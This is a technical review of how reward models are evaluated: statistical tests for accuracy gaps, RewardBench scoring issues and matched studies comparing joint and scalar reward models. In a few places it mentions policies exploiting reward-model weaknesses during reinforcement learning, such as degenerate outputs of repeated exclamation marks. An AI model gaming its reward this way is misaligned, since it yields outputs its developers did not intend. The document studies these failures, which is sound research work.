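Of the 22 extra Safety pairs, 18 come from harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. For some of these prompts, no language model had refused, so Lambert and colleagues inserted a stock apology as the rejected response. A model could gain points here just by scoring refusals lower. On the other 490 Safety pairs, the joint model's net gain is four pairs.

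Subset scores can also expose a faulty evaluation. The OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, which scored 4.9 points below PairRM in the earlier comparison, got one of 164 pairs right in C++ and all 164 in Python, even though the problems are the same in both languages. Skill at reading code wouldn't produce this pattern, but a formatting or scoring fault might. PairRM's lead over that model is therefore weaker evidence than the overall scores suggest.

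### The standard error of one accuracy

A benchmark contains a limited sample of the pairs it could have contained. If a model has accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error of that accuracy is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The scalar model scores 65.1% on the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 61% to 70%. The joint model's 65.8% is well inside that interval.

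The formula overstates the precision when pairs are related. The six code subsets contain the same 164 problems, so a model that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in JavaScript too. The 984 code pairs therefore carry less information than 984 separate problems would. One solution is to resample whole problems, keeping each problem's six versions together, and measure how much the gap varies.

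### Two models on the same pairs need a paired test

Comparing two separate confidence intervals is a poor way to test an accuracy gap, because both models are scored on the same pairs. Pairs that are easy for both models or hard for both add to the uncertainty of each accuracy, but only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better.

McNemar's test uses only those pairs. Let b be the number that only the joint model gets right, and c the number that only the scalar model gets right. The gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so b and c should be similar. The test statistic is:

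z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. When b + c is small, say under 25, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

If two models disagree on 10% of the Chat Hard pairs, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is about √(0.10/456), or 1.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 3.2 points. Readers may therefore miss a real difference if a paper reports only a separate confidence interval for each model.

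Calculating b and c requires each model's verdict on every pair. Dong and colleagues' table contains only category scores, but the number of errors in each subset still limits the values b and c can take.

**Mathematics.** The scalar model got 99 pairs wrong and the joint model got 23 wrong. The test is weakest if the models never erred on the same pair, but even then z is (99 − 23)/√(99 + 23), or 6.9. The choice of test pairs cannot plausibly explain this gain.

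On Safety, the joint model leads by 22 pairs. The lead is significant if the models disagree on fewer than 126 pairs, which requires them to share at least 25 errors. That is likely, because each model gets more than 50 pairs wrong in the same 136-pair subset.

On Chat Hard, the subset scores imply at least 11 disagreements, seven in favour of the joint model and four against. An exact test on a 7–4 split gives a p-value of 0.55. Any further disagreements would split evenly, so the gain of three pairs can't be significant.

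The four-pair losses on Chat and code are not significant either. With mathematics removed, the 0.5-point lead in the mean is about one standard error, if the models disagree on 2% of Chat pairs and 10% of the others.

Someone who looks through many subsets for a significant gain will probably find one. With 23 independent subsets and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 69%. It is best to name the subsets of interest before running the test, or to use a stricter threshold. The mathematics gain would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

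A significant result also applies only to the two trained models. Training with another random seed might give a different gap, and a paired test on one run of each model can't measure that variation.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

The required number of test pairs depends on the size of the gap, g, and on the share of pairs on which the models disagree, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, it is approximately:

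n = 7.85 × d / g²

If the models disagree on 10% of pairs and the true gap is 2 points, the test set needs n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 pairs. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

| Models disagree on | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 3,930 | 980 | 250 |
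| 10% of pairs | 7,850 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% of pairs | 15,700 | 3,930 | 980 |

At 10% disagreement, a test on the 456 Chat Hard pairs can detect a gap of about 4 points, and a test on all 2,985 RewardBench pairs can detect 1.6 points if each pair counts equally. A test on Chat Hard alone would therefore usually miss a true 2-point benefit from joint reading, so a non-significant result there is not evidence that the benefit is zero.

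A developer can estimate d beforehand by running both models on validation pairs. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, so building a larger set of one relevant kind, such as programs with small bugs, often makes more sense than adding a few pairs of every kind.

### Skipped subsets and ties

Dong and colleagues report the four main RewardBench categories but not the older test sets. Lambert and colleagues tested both models on these as well:

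| Older test set | Pairs | Scalar | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 6,192 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Anthropic, helpful, honest and harmless | 221 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1,741 | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| OpenAI summaries | 9,000 | 62.3 | 59.6 |

The unweighted averages are almost equal, at 74.9 and 74.6, because the smallest set counts as much as the largest. The joint model is behind on the other three sets. On the summaries, it trails by 2.7 points, or about 240 pairs, a gap that would be significant even if the two models never got the same pair wrong. If all 17,154 pairs counted equally, the joint model would be about 1.7 points behind.

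These labels are noisy, which is partly why Lambert and colleagues give them less weight. But random label noise affects both models and tends to shrink the gap between them, so it doesn't explain why the scalar model leads. Including the older sets at half weight reduces the joint model's overall lead from 2.45 points to 2.1.

Ties can also count against scalar models, because RewardBench treats equal scores as a loss. Lambert and colleagues ran the models at 16-bit precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. A scalar model could therefore give two nearly identical programs the same rounded score and lose a pair it would have ranked correctly at higher precision.

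Lambert and colleagues prompted language models as judges, and some got scores such as 98.5% on a subset of 100 pairs, which implies half credit for some verdicts. If a joint model gets half a point for an undecided pair and a scalar model gets none, the scoring rule creates part of the gap. The simplest remedy is to compute final scores at 32-bit precision, give both models half a point for a tie and report the number of ties.

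### Best-of-four scoring in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six categories, it replaces pairs with sets of four responses, one correct and three wrong, so guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the categories.

| Category | Prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
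| Factuality | 475 | Detecting false statements |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Checking constraints such as avoiding a letter |
| Mathematics | 183 | Finding the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing when appropriate |
| Focus | 495 | Rejecting answers that are off topic |
| Ties | 102 | Treating equally correct answers alike |

The mathematics category avoids the main flaw of the original. Language models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions without being told to make mistakes, and people checked every set. A gain here is better evidence of mathematical judgement, although with 183 prompts, the smallest detectable gap is about 6.5 points if the models disagree on 10% of the prompts.

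Gaps between models tend to look larger with four responses because a scalar model has to rank the correct response above all three others. If the three comparisons were independent, 90% accuracy on pairs would become 0.9³, or 73%, and 92% would become 78%, so a 2-point gap would become a 5-point gap. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share the correct response, but gains on the two benchmarks still aren't interchangeable.

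A joint model that reads two responses at a time needs a rule for picking one of four, such as comparing every pair. Part of any gain may then come from combining many comparisons, as with PairRanker. A joint model that reads all four at once needs only one run, but its task differs from the one used in pairwise training.

The leaderboard doesn't show whether joint reading helps. Malik and colleagues tested language models as judges in two ways, asking them to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response alone. They report only the better score for each model, so some scores come from joint reading and others from separate encoding. Reporting both scores for every model would have been more useful here, because readers could then compare the two methods on the same model.

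The Ties category causes a different difficulty because it requires scores on a common scale. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. PairRM's score for a response depends on which response it is compared with, and a model that outputs only "A" or "B" has no score for a single response.

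Researchers sometimes leave the category out for this reason. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which gives a judge all four responses at once, drops Ties and keeps 1,763 prompts. It sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining category for development, which leaves only 60 for testing precise instruction following. With 60 prompts, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

Leaving out Ties also changes how models compare. LMUnit, a judge built on Qwen2.5-72B, averages 82.1 with Ties and 80.5 without. Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3-4B rises from 75.5 to 77.1, so the gap between the two shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.4. A paper that skips a category should recalculate the baseline's average without it.

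### Do benchmark gains predict results after training?

Even a real gain on a benchmark may not produce a better language model. The evidence depends on how developers use the reward model.

RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and had 113 reward models choose among them. A model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of the responses it chose. But the models covered a wide range of scores, so the correlation is weak evidence that a model two points ahead would choose better responses.

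The relation is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for RLHF. Poor reward models produced poor chat models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

Two other factors mattered more. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the chat model came from different base checkpoints, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. An experiment that compares joint and scalar models after training should start both from the same lineage as the chat model.

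The original RewardBench may be even less informative for comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among these models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. One possible reason is that developers had begun to optimise for the benchmark's pairs, such as the mathematics pairs, whose solutions come from two sources.

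Dong and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence. They trained one chat model with their scalar reward model and another with UltraRM, which scored 24.0 points lower on RewardBench's Reasoning category. The first chat model scored only 1.8 points higher on GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics (80.7 against 78.9), and 0.9 points higher on HumanEval, a test of programming (64.6 against 63.7). The very large Reasoning gap therefore came with small differences between the chat models, though these are single runs and the reward models differ in many ways.

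They did not run the corresponding test with their joint model. To rank several responses per prompt, they chose the scalar model because its compute grows only linearly with the number of responses and a length penalty is easier to subtract from a single score. It is still unknown whether the 76 extra mathematics pairs would have led to a better chat model.

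## Weigh the studies that hold base model and data fixed

Several teams have trained a joint and a scalar reward model from the same checkpoint on the same preference data. The joint model scored anywhere from 1.5 points below the scalar model to almost 11 points above it. In each case the models also differ in something besides joint reading, such as the loss or the readout, and sometimes that difference could explain the whole gap.

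### Joint scoring of images and video

Yang and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained their joint model and a scalar baseline on the same 73,000 samples, starting from each of two base models, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The table also shows how the base models did without preference training, when prompted to pick the better of two responses.

| Test set | Molmo2 joint | Molmo2 scalar | Molmo2 untrained | Qwen3-VL joint | Qwen3-VL scalar | Qwen3-VL untrained |
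|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (image, pairs) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (image, pairs) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 65.9 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (image, pairs) | 88.8 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 |
| VideoRewardBench (video, pairs) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 64.9 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
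| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 63.5 |

On Molmo2, joint scoring leads on all six test sets. On Qwen3-VL, the scalar model leads on the three sets of image pairs, by 2.3 to 4.1 points, and joint scoring leads on the other three, by 6.8 to 9.2 points. The lead on VideoRewardBench is the least likely to be due to chance, because that set has 1,563 pairs. The lead on MR²Bench-Image is larger but amounts to 22 of 240 prompts.

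More than a third of the Molmo2 gain comes from MM-RLHF RewardBench, where the models are 24.1 points apart. The published scores are consistent with a set of only 170 pairs, so the gap is 41 pairs. The scalar Qwen3-VL model scores 88.8 on this benchmark, the same as the joint Molmo2 model, so scoring responses separately does not generally hurt performance on these pairs.

### Signs of a weak baseline

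The scalar Molmo2 model averages 5.7 points less than the same network without preference training, which suggests that its training went badly. If so, part of the 10.8-point gain comes from a poor baseline.

With Qwen3-VL, the untrained model does as well as the joint model or slightly better on the three sets where joint scoring beats scalar scoring. Joint scoring leads there only because training made the scalar model worse.

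The untrained models are not a neutral reference, however, because their scores may include a benefit from joint reading. They read two responses together, and on the best-of-four sets they compared all six pairs and picked the response with the most wins. The joint format may also help a model keep abilities it already had, which would be a real advantage but a different one from learning to compare responses.

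The joint Qwen3-VL model and its baseline may not have been trained on the same data either. Yang and colleagues also list a joint Qwen3-VL model in their main results, and its scores equal those of the joint model above on five test sets and differ by 0.3 on the sixth. They trained their main Molmo2 model on 436,000 samples but don't say how many they used for Qwen3-VL. If both sets of scores come from one model trained on all 436,000 samples, the joint model had about six times as many as its baseline. The comparison is matched if that model was trained on only the 73,000 samples.

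### Lists, design choices and the first response

Yang and colleagues credit joint scoring with "direct comparative reasoning" and suggest that the benefit of attention between responses depends on the base model. The loss is another candidate, because their cross-entropy loss differs from the Bradley–Terry loss when a prompt has more than two responses. With four, it is:

L = −log [ exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ]

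Suppose the best response scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4 each. The loss is 0.85, and all four scores affect it. The Bradley–Terry loss for the best response paired with one of the others is 0.37 and depends on only those two scores.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how they converted longer lists into pairs for the scalar baseline. If they kept one pair per list, the baseline learned from fewer responses. The difference could be large for Nectar, a text dataset with seven responses per prompt that supplies 11% of the full training data. Training on lists also resembles the best-of-four tests, so it could explain two of the joint model's three leads on Qwen3-VL. It is less likely to explain the lead on VideoRewardBench, which contains only pairs.

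Yang and colleagues also made their design choices on the joint model, using the same six test sets. They compared six versions of the layers that produce the score (averages from 60.5 to 64.8), several ways of summarising a response (62.7 to 64.8) and two losses (63.8 and 64.8), and kept the best option each time. They report no similar search for the scalar model. Most of the alternatives are within about two points of the best, so this selection can't explain the Molmo2 gain, but an advantage of a point or two would matter on Qwen3-VL.

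Because of the causal mask, only scores after the first can reflect a comparison. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to prevent a preference for one position, but they don't report how much changing an earlier response affects a later score. The benchmark averages alone therefore can't show whether the model uses its ability to attend to earlier responses.

### The policy-training result

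Yang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt (four in this study), scores them and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Test of open-ended answers | Before training | Joint reward model | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
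| LLaVA-Bench, score | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal, score from 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

They attribute the difference to the comparative reward signal, which they say makes training more stable, but the runs also used different settings. In the table below, LoRA means training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

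| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All except the vision part | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | Gains on all three tests |
| Scalar | LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | The result reported above |
| Scalar | LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Answers became repeated exclamation marks |
| Scalar | Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
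| Scalar | Full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | WildVision fell to 53.4 |

Yang and colleagues ran the scalar model four times, but never with the joint run's learning rate and KL penalty. The two runs that failed worst had a penalty less than half as strong as the joint run's, which gives a model more freedom to find answers that the reward model overrates. The last run had a penalty ten times as strong and a learning rate a tenth as high, which may have left the model little room to improve. A fair test would include a scalar run with the joint run's settings.

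The explanation about comparative rewards is also incomplete. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, so even with a scalar reward model, the policy learns only from how each response compares with the other three. A joint reward model could still rank the four responses more accurately, but that gain in accuracy would be subject to the same doubts about the baseline.

### DeepSeek's two baselines

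DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a scalar and a joint model, both trained on text, as baselines for a different method. Both were built from Gemma-2-27B and trained on the same preference data. The scalar baseline uses the Bradley–Terry loss. The joint baseline follows PairRM and picks a response by the sign of a single number.

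The published results are inconsistent. Each model's RewardBench total equals the average of the other model's category scores (second row).

| Test | Scalar | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, published total | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, average of the published categories | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Overall, with the published totals | 68.6 | 69.0 |
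| Overall, with the category averages | 70.0 | 67.6 |

PPE tests reward models on crowdsourced preferences and on questions with checkable answers, and RMB tests judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The joint model is 0.4 points ahead overall with the published totals, but 2.4 points behind if the totals are swapped.

A third baseline writes a critique of each response before scoring it. In one setting, it scored 56.2 on Safety and 91.0 on Reasoning, for an average of 82.4. Those two category scores are close to the ones listed for the joint model (52.3 and 92.0), although this baseline scores responses separately. The category rows may therefore have the wrong labels while the totals are correct. This is weak evidence, because two models trained on the same data could share a weakness on Safety whether or not they read responses together.

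Whichever version is right, the RewardBench gap comes from Safety, where the two models are 23.4 points apart. They differ by at most 2.2 points in each of the other three categories, so the total is weak evidence about whether joint reading helps on subtle errors.

The results on PPE correctness are consistent with their own averages, and they show no general advantage for joint reading:

| Subset | Scalar | Joint | Difference |
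|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.8 | 68.3 | −0.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.2 | 74.7 | +1.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 55.0 | −1.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 68.8 | 63.1 | −5.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.0 | 62.9 | −3.1 |

The joint model leads only in mathematics and is furthest behind in programming. The two Llama models of Dong and colleagues showed a similar split on RewardBench, where the joint model had a large lead in mathematics but no lead in code.

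The scoring rule can also affect the comparison, as it may on RMB. The scalar and joint models score almost the same on helpfulness pairs, at 83.0 and 83.3, but the scalar model leads by 64.0 to 59.9 on sets with more than two responses. A set counts as correct only if the best response beats each of the others. A scalar model uses the same score for the best response in every comparison, so its errors tend to fall in the same sets. If a joint model's errors are more independent, it gets more sets wrong even when it gets just as many pairs right. The two parts of RMB may also differ in difficulty.

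Liu and colleagues say they used all compatible settings for the baselines, but they don't describe a separate search for each one, and the baselines were not the focus of their work. The baselines also score well below Skywork's scalar model on RewardBench, where it gets 94.1 with the same Gemma-2-27B base. But Skywork's model did worse than the baselines on both parts of PPE, so their low RewardBench scores probably reflect the training data more than poor tuning.

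### GRAM and the effect of a new output layer

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain for joint reading in text. The paper's own method adds an extra stage of training, but it also compares two plain baselines, both trained from the same Llama chat model on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The joint baseline reads both responses and answers "A" or "B". The scalar baseline has a new output layer and uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

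| Test | 8B scalar | 8B joint | Difference | 3B scalar | 3B joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, held-out pairs | 69.3 | 66.8 | −2.5 | 68.3 | 65.3 | −3.0 |
| RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | +5.9 | 72.8 | 78.8 | +6.0 |
| HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 | +4.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 | +1.1 |

The joint model is worse on pairs like those in its training data and better on unfamiliar ones. If joint reading made comparison easier in general, it should have helped on both.

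Wang, Gan and colleagues argue that the scalar model overfits because its task is too easy to learn. The joint model's inputs are longer and more varied, which they say makes its task harder and so encourages it to generalise. In their account, joint reading may matter because it makes the training task harder, rather than because it makes comparison more precise.

Another of their baselines supports the overfitting explanation. They trained the 8B scalar model with an added loss for generating text, which helps the network keep its language abilities. The model's RewardBench score rose from 74.1 to 77.4, closing more than half of the gap with the joint baseline. On the held-out pairs it scored 72.7, 5.9 points above the joint baseline. At 3B, the added loss lowered the RewardBench score by 1.6 points, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

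The loss is a minor difference here. If Z_A and Z_B are the network's raw outputs for the two letters, and the softmax covers only those letters, the loss for a pair where A is better is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with raw outputs in place of scores. The main difference is the readout, which may give the joint model the same advantage as in the comparison by Dong and colleagues.

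The joint model had two further advantages. Its prompt described the task, with criteria such as relevance and clarity. It also used order averaging at test time.

Both baselines used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that Dong and colleagues used for their scalar Llama model. A high rate could contribute to overfitting, and a learning rate search for each model would show whether it did. The scalar score of 74.1 is also far below what other developers achieved when they trained the same checkpoint on different data and scored above 90.

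Wang, Gan and colleagues then trained chat models with PPO. On AlpacaEval, the one trained with the joint baseline had a win rate of 6.8%, compared with 5.3% for the one trained with the improved scalar model. After correcting for length, the win rates were 5.8% and 4.1%. The joint model's reward measured how much better each response was than a reference response from the chat model, so the two runs differed in the form of the reward as well as in whether the reward model read two responses together.

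### The readout can matter without joint reading

An experiment on generated images helps separate the effect of the readout from that of joint reading. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models from the same two-billion-parameter network, and both scored each image separately. One produced its score with a new output layer. The other used the probability that the network answers "Yes" when asked whether an image fits its description.

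The "Yes" model was 2 points less accurate on human preferences but kept much more of the base model's ability to count objects and recognise where they are. This resembles the GRAM result, where the model that answered with an existing token did worse on familiar preferences and better on other tests. Such a pattern can therefore arise without joint reading.

The size of the effect may not carry over to text. Su and colleagues subtracted one "Yes" probability from the other and applied the logistic function to the difference. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted probability can't exceed 73%. This cap, which GPM without β also has, may explain part of the 2-point loss.

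The opposite mistake is to credit a gain to joint processing when the model's encoder processes each input separately. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compares pairwise and pointwise reward models for pictures of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise model was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise model on 91%. *ReinDriveGen* credits the gain to "jointly contrasting two samples within a shared forward pass".

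But both models use the same frozen image encoder, which summarises each picture as a vector. The pairwise model appears to compare those vectors only afterwards, so the details of one picture can't influence how the encoder processes the other. That makes it closer to GPM than to PairRM in the two-by-two table. The pointwise model's scores are also limited to between 0 and 1, which could cap its predicted probabilities at 73% as well. The 4-point gain is better evidence for a more flexible output form than for joint reading.

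### Judges that reason before their verdict

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict or score. This adds another difference, because a joint model writes one text about both responses, while a separate model writes one about each. The texts can differ in length, content and quality, and the model that writes more uses more computation.

*J1* (2025) compares judges of this kind, trained with reinforcement learning. The best pairwise judge changed its verdict on up to 20% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. The pointwise judge can't have this problem, but it can give both responses the same score, which happened on as few as 9% of pairs. The pointwise judge did better on position-consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both orders. Prompted Llama chat models showed the same trend.

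Which judge scores higher can depend on how the measure treats ties and inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a pairwise judge is inconsistent on 20% of pairs and right on 75% of the rest, while a pointwise judge ties on 9% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest. The pairwise judge scores higher if the measure excludes ties and inconsistent verdicts, but the pointwise judge scores higher, about 64% to 60%, if they count as errors.

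| Measure | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders, ties count as wrong | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| One random order, ties count as half | 70.0% | 68.2% |

The same verdicts put the pointwise judge ahead on the first measure and the pairwise judge ahead on the second. *J1* is therefore good evidence that separate scoring avoids order effects, but it doesn't show which way of reading gives better judgement. If the pairwise judge gave graded verdicts, averaging them over both orders would resolve most of its conflicts.

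The DeepSeek results give a rough estimate of how much written reasoning adds. The scalar baseline scored 68.6 overall and the version that first wrote a critique of each response scored 68.7, though the two also differed in training and computation. In the 70-billion-parameter experiment on HelpSteer2 by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, writing a justification lowered the joint model's score by 1.9 points. Both results suggest that a comparison should include versions without written reasoning, but they don't show that reasoning is useless, since later judges learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

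Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek's main model pointwise because it gives each response its own score. The name can mislead, because the model takes all the responses in one input and writes about them before scoring, so it uses joint reading. Showing it the whole list brought no clear gain over showing it two responses at a time (62.3 versus 62.1 on helpfulness, and 57.0 versus 57.5 on harmlessness).

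### An early comparison and a recent production system

Training both kinds of model on the same data predates most of this work. In 2023, researchers at Google compared them for SLiC-HF, a method for training language models to write summaries that people prefer. Both models started from the same T5 network. The joint model took two summaries and picked the better one, while the separate model labeled a single summary as good or bad. The joint model was slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons.

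The labels are the main confound. To train the separate model, the researchers marked the preferred summary in each pair as good and the other as bad. If both summaries were good, the model still had to learn that one was bad, without having the other as input. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The small joint advantage could therefore come from the training target.

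*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent matched pair from Meta, used for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained a scalar and a joint reward model from Llama 3.1 70B on the same preference datasets. The scalar model guides reinforcement learning, and both models then evaluate the resulting chat models, to make it easier to catch one that exploits a single reward model's weaknesses.

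Their results also show why both models need to be trained on the same version of a dataset. The scalar model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 57.5% of the static-chat pairs collected in late December, while the one trained on data up to late December was right on 74.2%. If a joint model had the December data and its baseline had the September data, that 16.7-point gap would come from the data, not from joint attention.

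### Attention between passages in document search

The closest experiment outside reward modeling concerns search engines. Set-Encoder (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) ranks text passages by how well they answer a query. It processes each passage with the query in its own sequence and gives every sequence a special token that the other sequences can attend to, which lets limited information pass between passages. The order of the passages doesn't affect the result.

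This design lets researchers add or remove attention between passages while keeping most of the network unchanged. The advantage of this attention over separate scoring was clearest when the task depended on the other passages, for example when a good ranking had to avoid repetition, which separate scoring can't detect.

Most preference data differs from bug labels, since whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on the program beside it. Joint reading might help more when the judge reacted to a contrast between the responses, as ChatGPT may have done in the PairRanker experiment. Passage ranking is an imperfect guide to whether it does, because passages in a search result are rarely near copies of each other and the special tokens carry less information than full attention between responses.

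### The matched studies side by side

The table gives the joint model's score minus the scalar model's where both are available. It includes the comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues from earlier sections. The gaps come from different tests, so they shouldn't be averaged.

| Study | Base model | Joint minus separate | What else could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
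| Yang and colleagues | Molmo2-4B | +10.8, six test sets | Weak baseline, training on lists, design chosen on the joint model |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | +2.1, six test sets | Training on lists, possibly more data for the joint model |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | +0.4 or −2.4, four test sets | Contradictory RewardBench results, no separate tuning described |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +5.9 on RewardBench, −2.5 on familiar pairs | New output layer, task prompt, order averaging, shared learning rate |
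| Wang, Gan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +6.0 on RewardBench, −3.0 on familiar pairs | The same as for the 8B model |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.45 on RewardBench | New output layer, learning rate, source of the mathematics solutions |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, chat version | −1.5 on RewardBench | New output layer, checkpoints chosen on the test set |
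| *J1* | Llama chat models | Separate judge ahead when both orders must be right | Written reasoning, treatment of ties and conflicts |
| SLiC-HF | T5 | Joint slightly ahead | Good-or-bad labels for the separate model |
| *ReinDriveGen* | Frozen image encoder | +4 on driving scenes | Encoder apparently reads each picture separately, limited range of scores |
| Set-Encoder | Passage-ranking encoder | Joint ahead mainly when novelty counts | Different task, narrow channel between passages |

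## Run an experiment in which only joint reading changes

The matched studies kept the base model and the data fixed, but each changed something besides joint reading, usually the readout or the loss. An attention mask avoids this. A developer puts the prompt and both responses in one input and trains two versions of the same model. The joint version uses ordinary attention, while the masked version prevents either response from attending to the other. If nothing else differs, a gap between their results comes from joint reading or from chance.

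No published study appears to have used such a mask to test joint reading in a reward model. Yang and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but their scalar baseline also changed the input format and the loss. Researchers have used the mask in related fields and to speed up training, and their results help in designing the experiment.

### The mask and the positions in a causal decoder

In a causal decoder, the first response can't attend to the second, so the mask only has to stop the second from attending to the first. The table shows a prompt of two tokens (P1, P2), a first response (F1, F2) and a second response (S1, S2).

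| Token | Ordinary position | Reset position | Joint version attends to | Masked version attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | P1 | P1 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
| F1 | 3 | 3 | P1, P2, F1 | P1, P2, F1 |
| F2 | 4 | 4 | P1, P2, F1, F2 | P1, P2, F1, F2 |
| S1 | 5 | 3 | P1, P2, F1, F2, S1 | P1, P2, S1 |
| S2 | 6 | 4 | P1, P2, F1, F2, S1, S2 | P1, P2, S1, S2 |

The mask alone doesn't reproduce separate encoding. S1 is at position 5, but would be at position 3 if it directly followed the prompt. Most current decoders use the distance between tokens to compute attention, so the gap changes how S1 attends to the prompt. The gap also reveals the first response's length. Resetting the positions of S1 and S2 to 3 and 4 fixes both problems. The second response then has the same inputs at the same distances as in a separate run on just the prompt and that response, and the two computations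 agree up to rounding.

Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, use this mask and these positions to save computation. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Because the network processes each prompt once instead of twice, training ran 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast and converged as before. *CuBridge* (2026) describes the mask as common in reward model training too, so many developers already have most of the code for the control. FlashAttention-3, a fast attention program, doesn't easily accept such masks, so Wang and Hegde used the slower but more flexible FlexAttention. Both versions of the experiment should use the same attention program.

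### Why the joint version keeps its ordinary positions

Resetting the positions in the joint version too would leave the mask as the only difference, but results in *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) suggest that this could severely impair the joint version. The paper compares language models trained to rank 25 films or books for a user, with and without attention between the candidates. The table gives nDCG@5, which measures the quality of the top five places (1 is perfect), for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on films.

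| Attention between candidates | Positions | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 0.768 |
| No | Ordinary | 0.730 |
| No | Reset | 0.726 |
| Yes | Reset | 0.247 |

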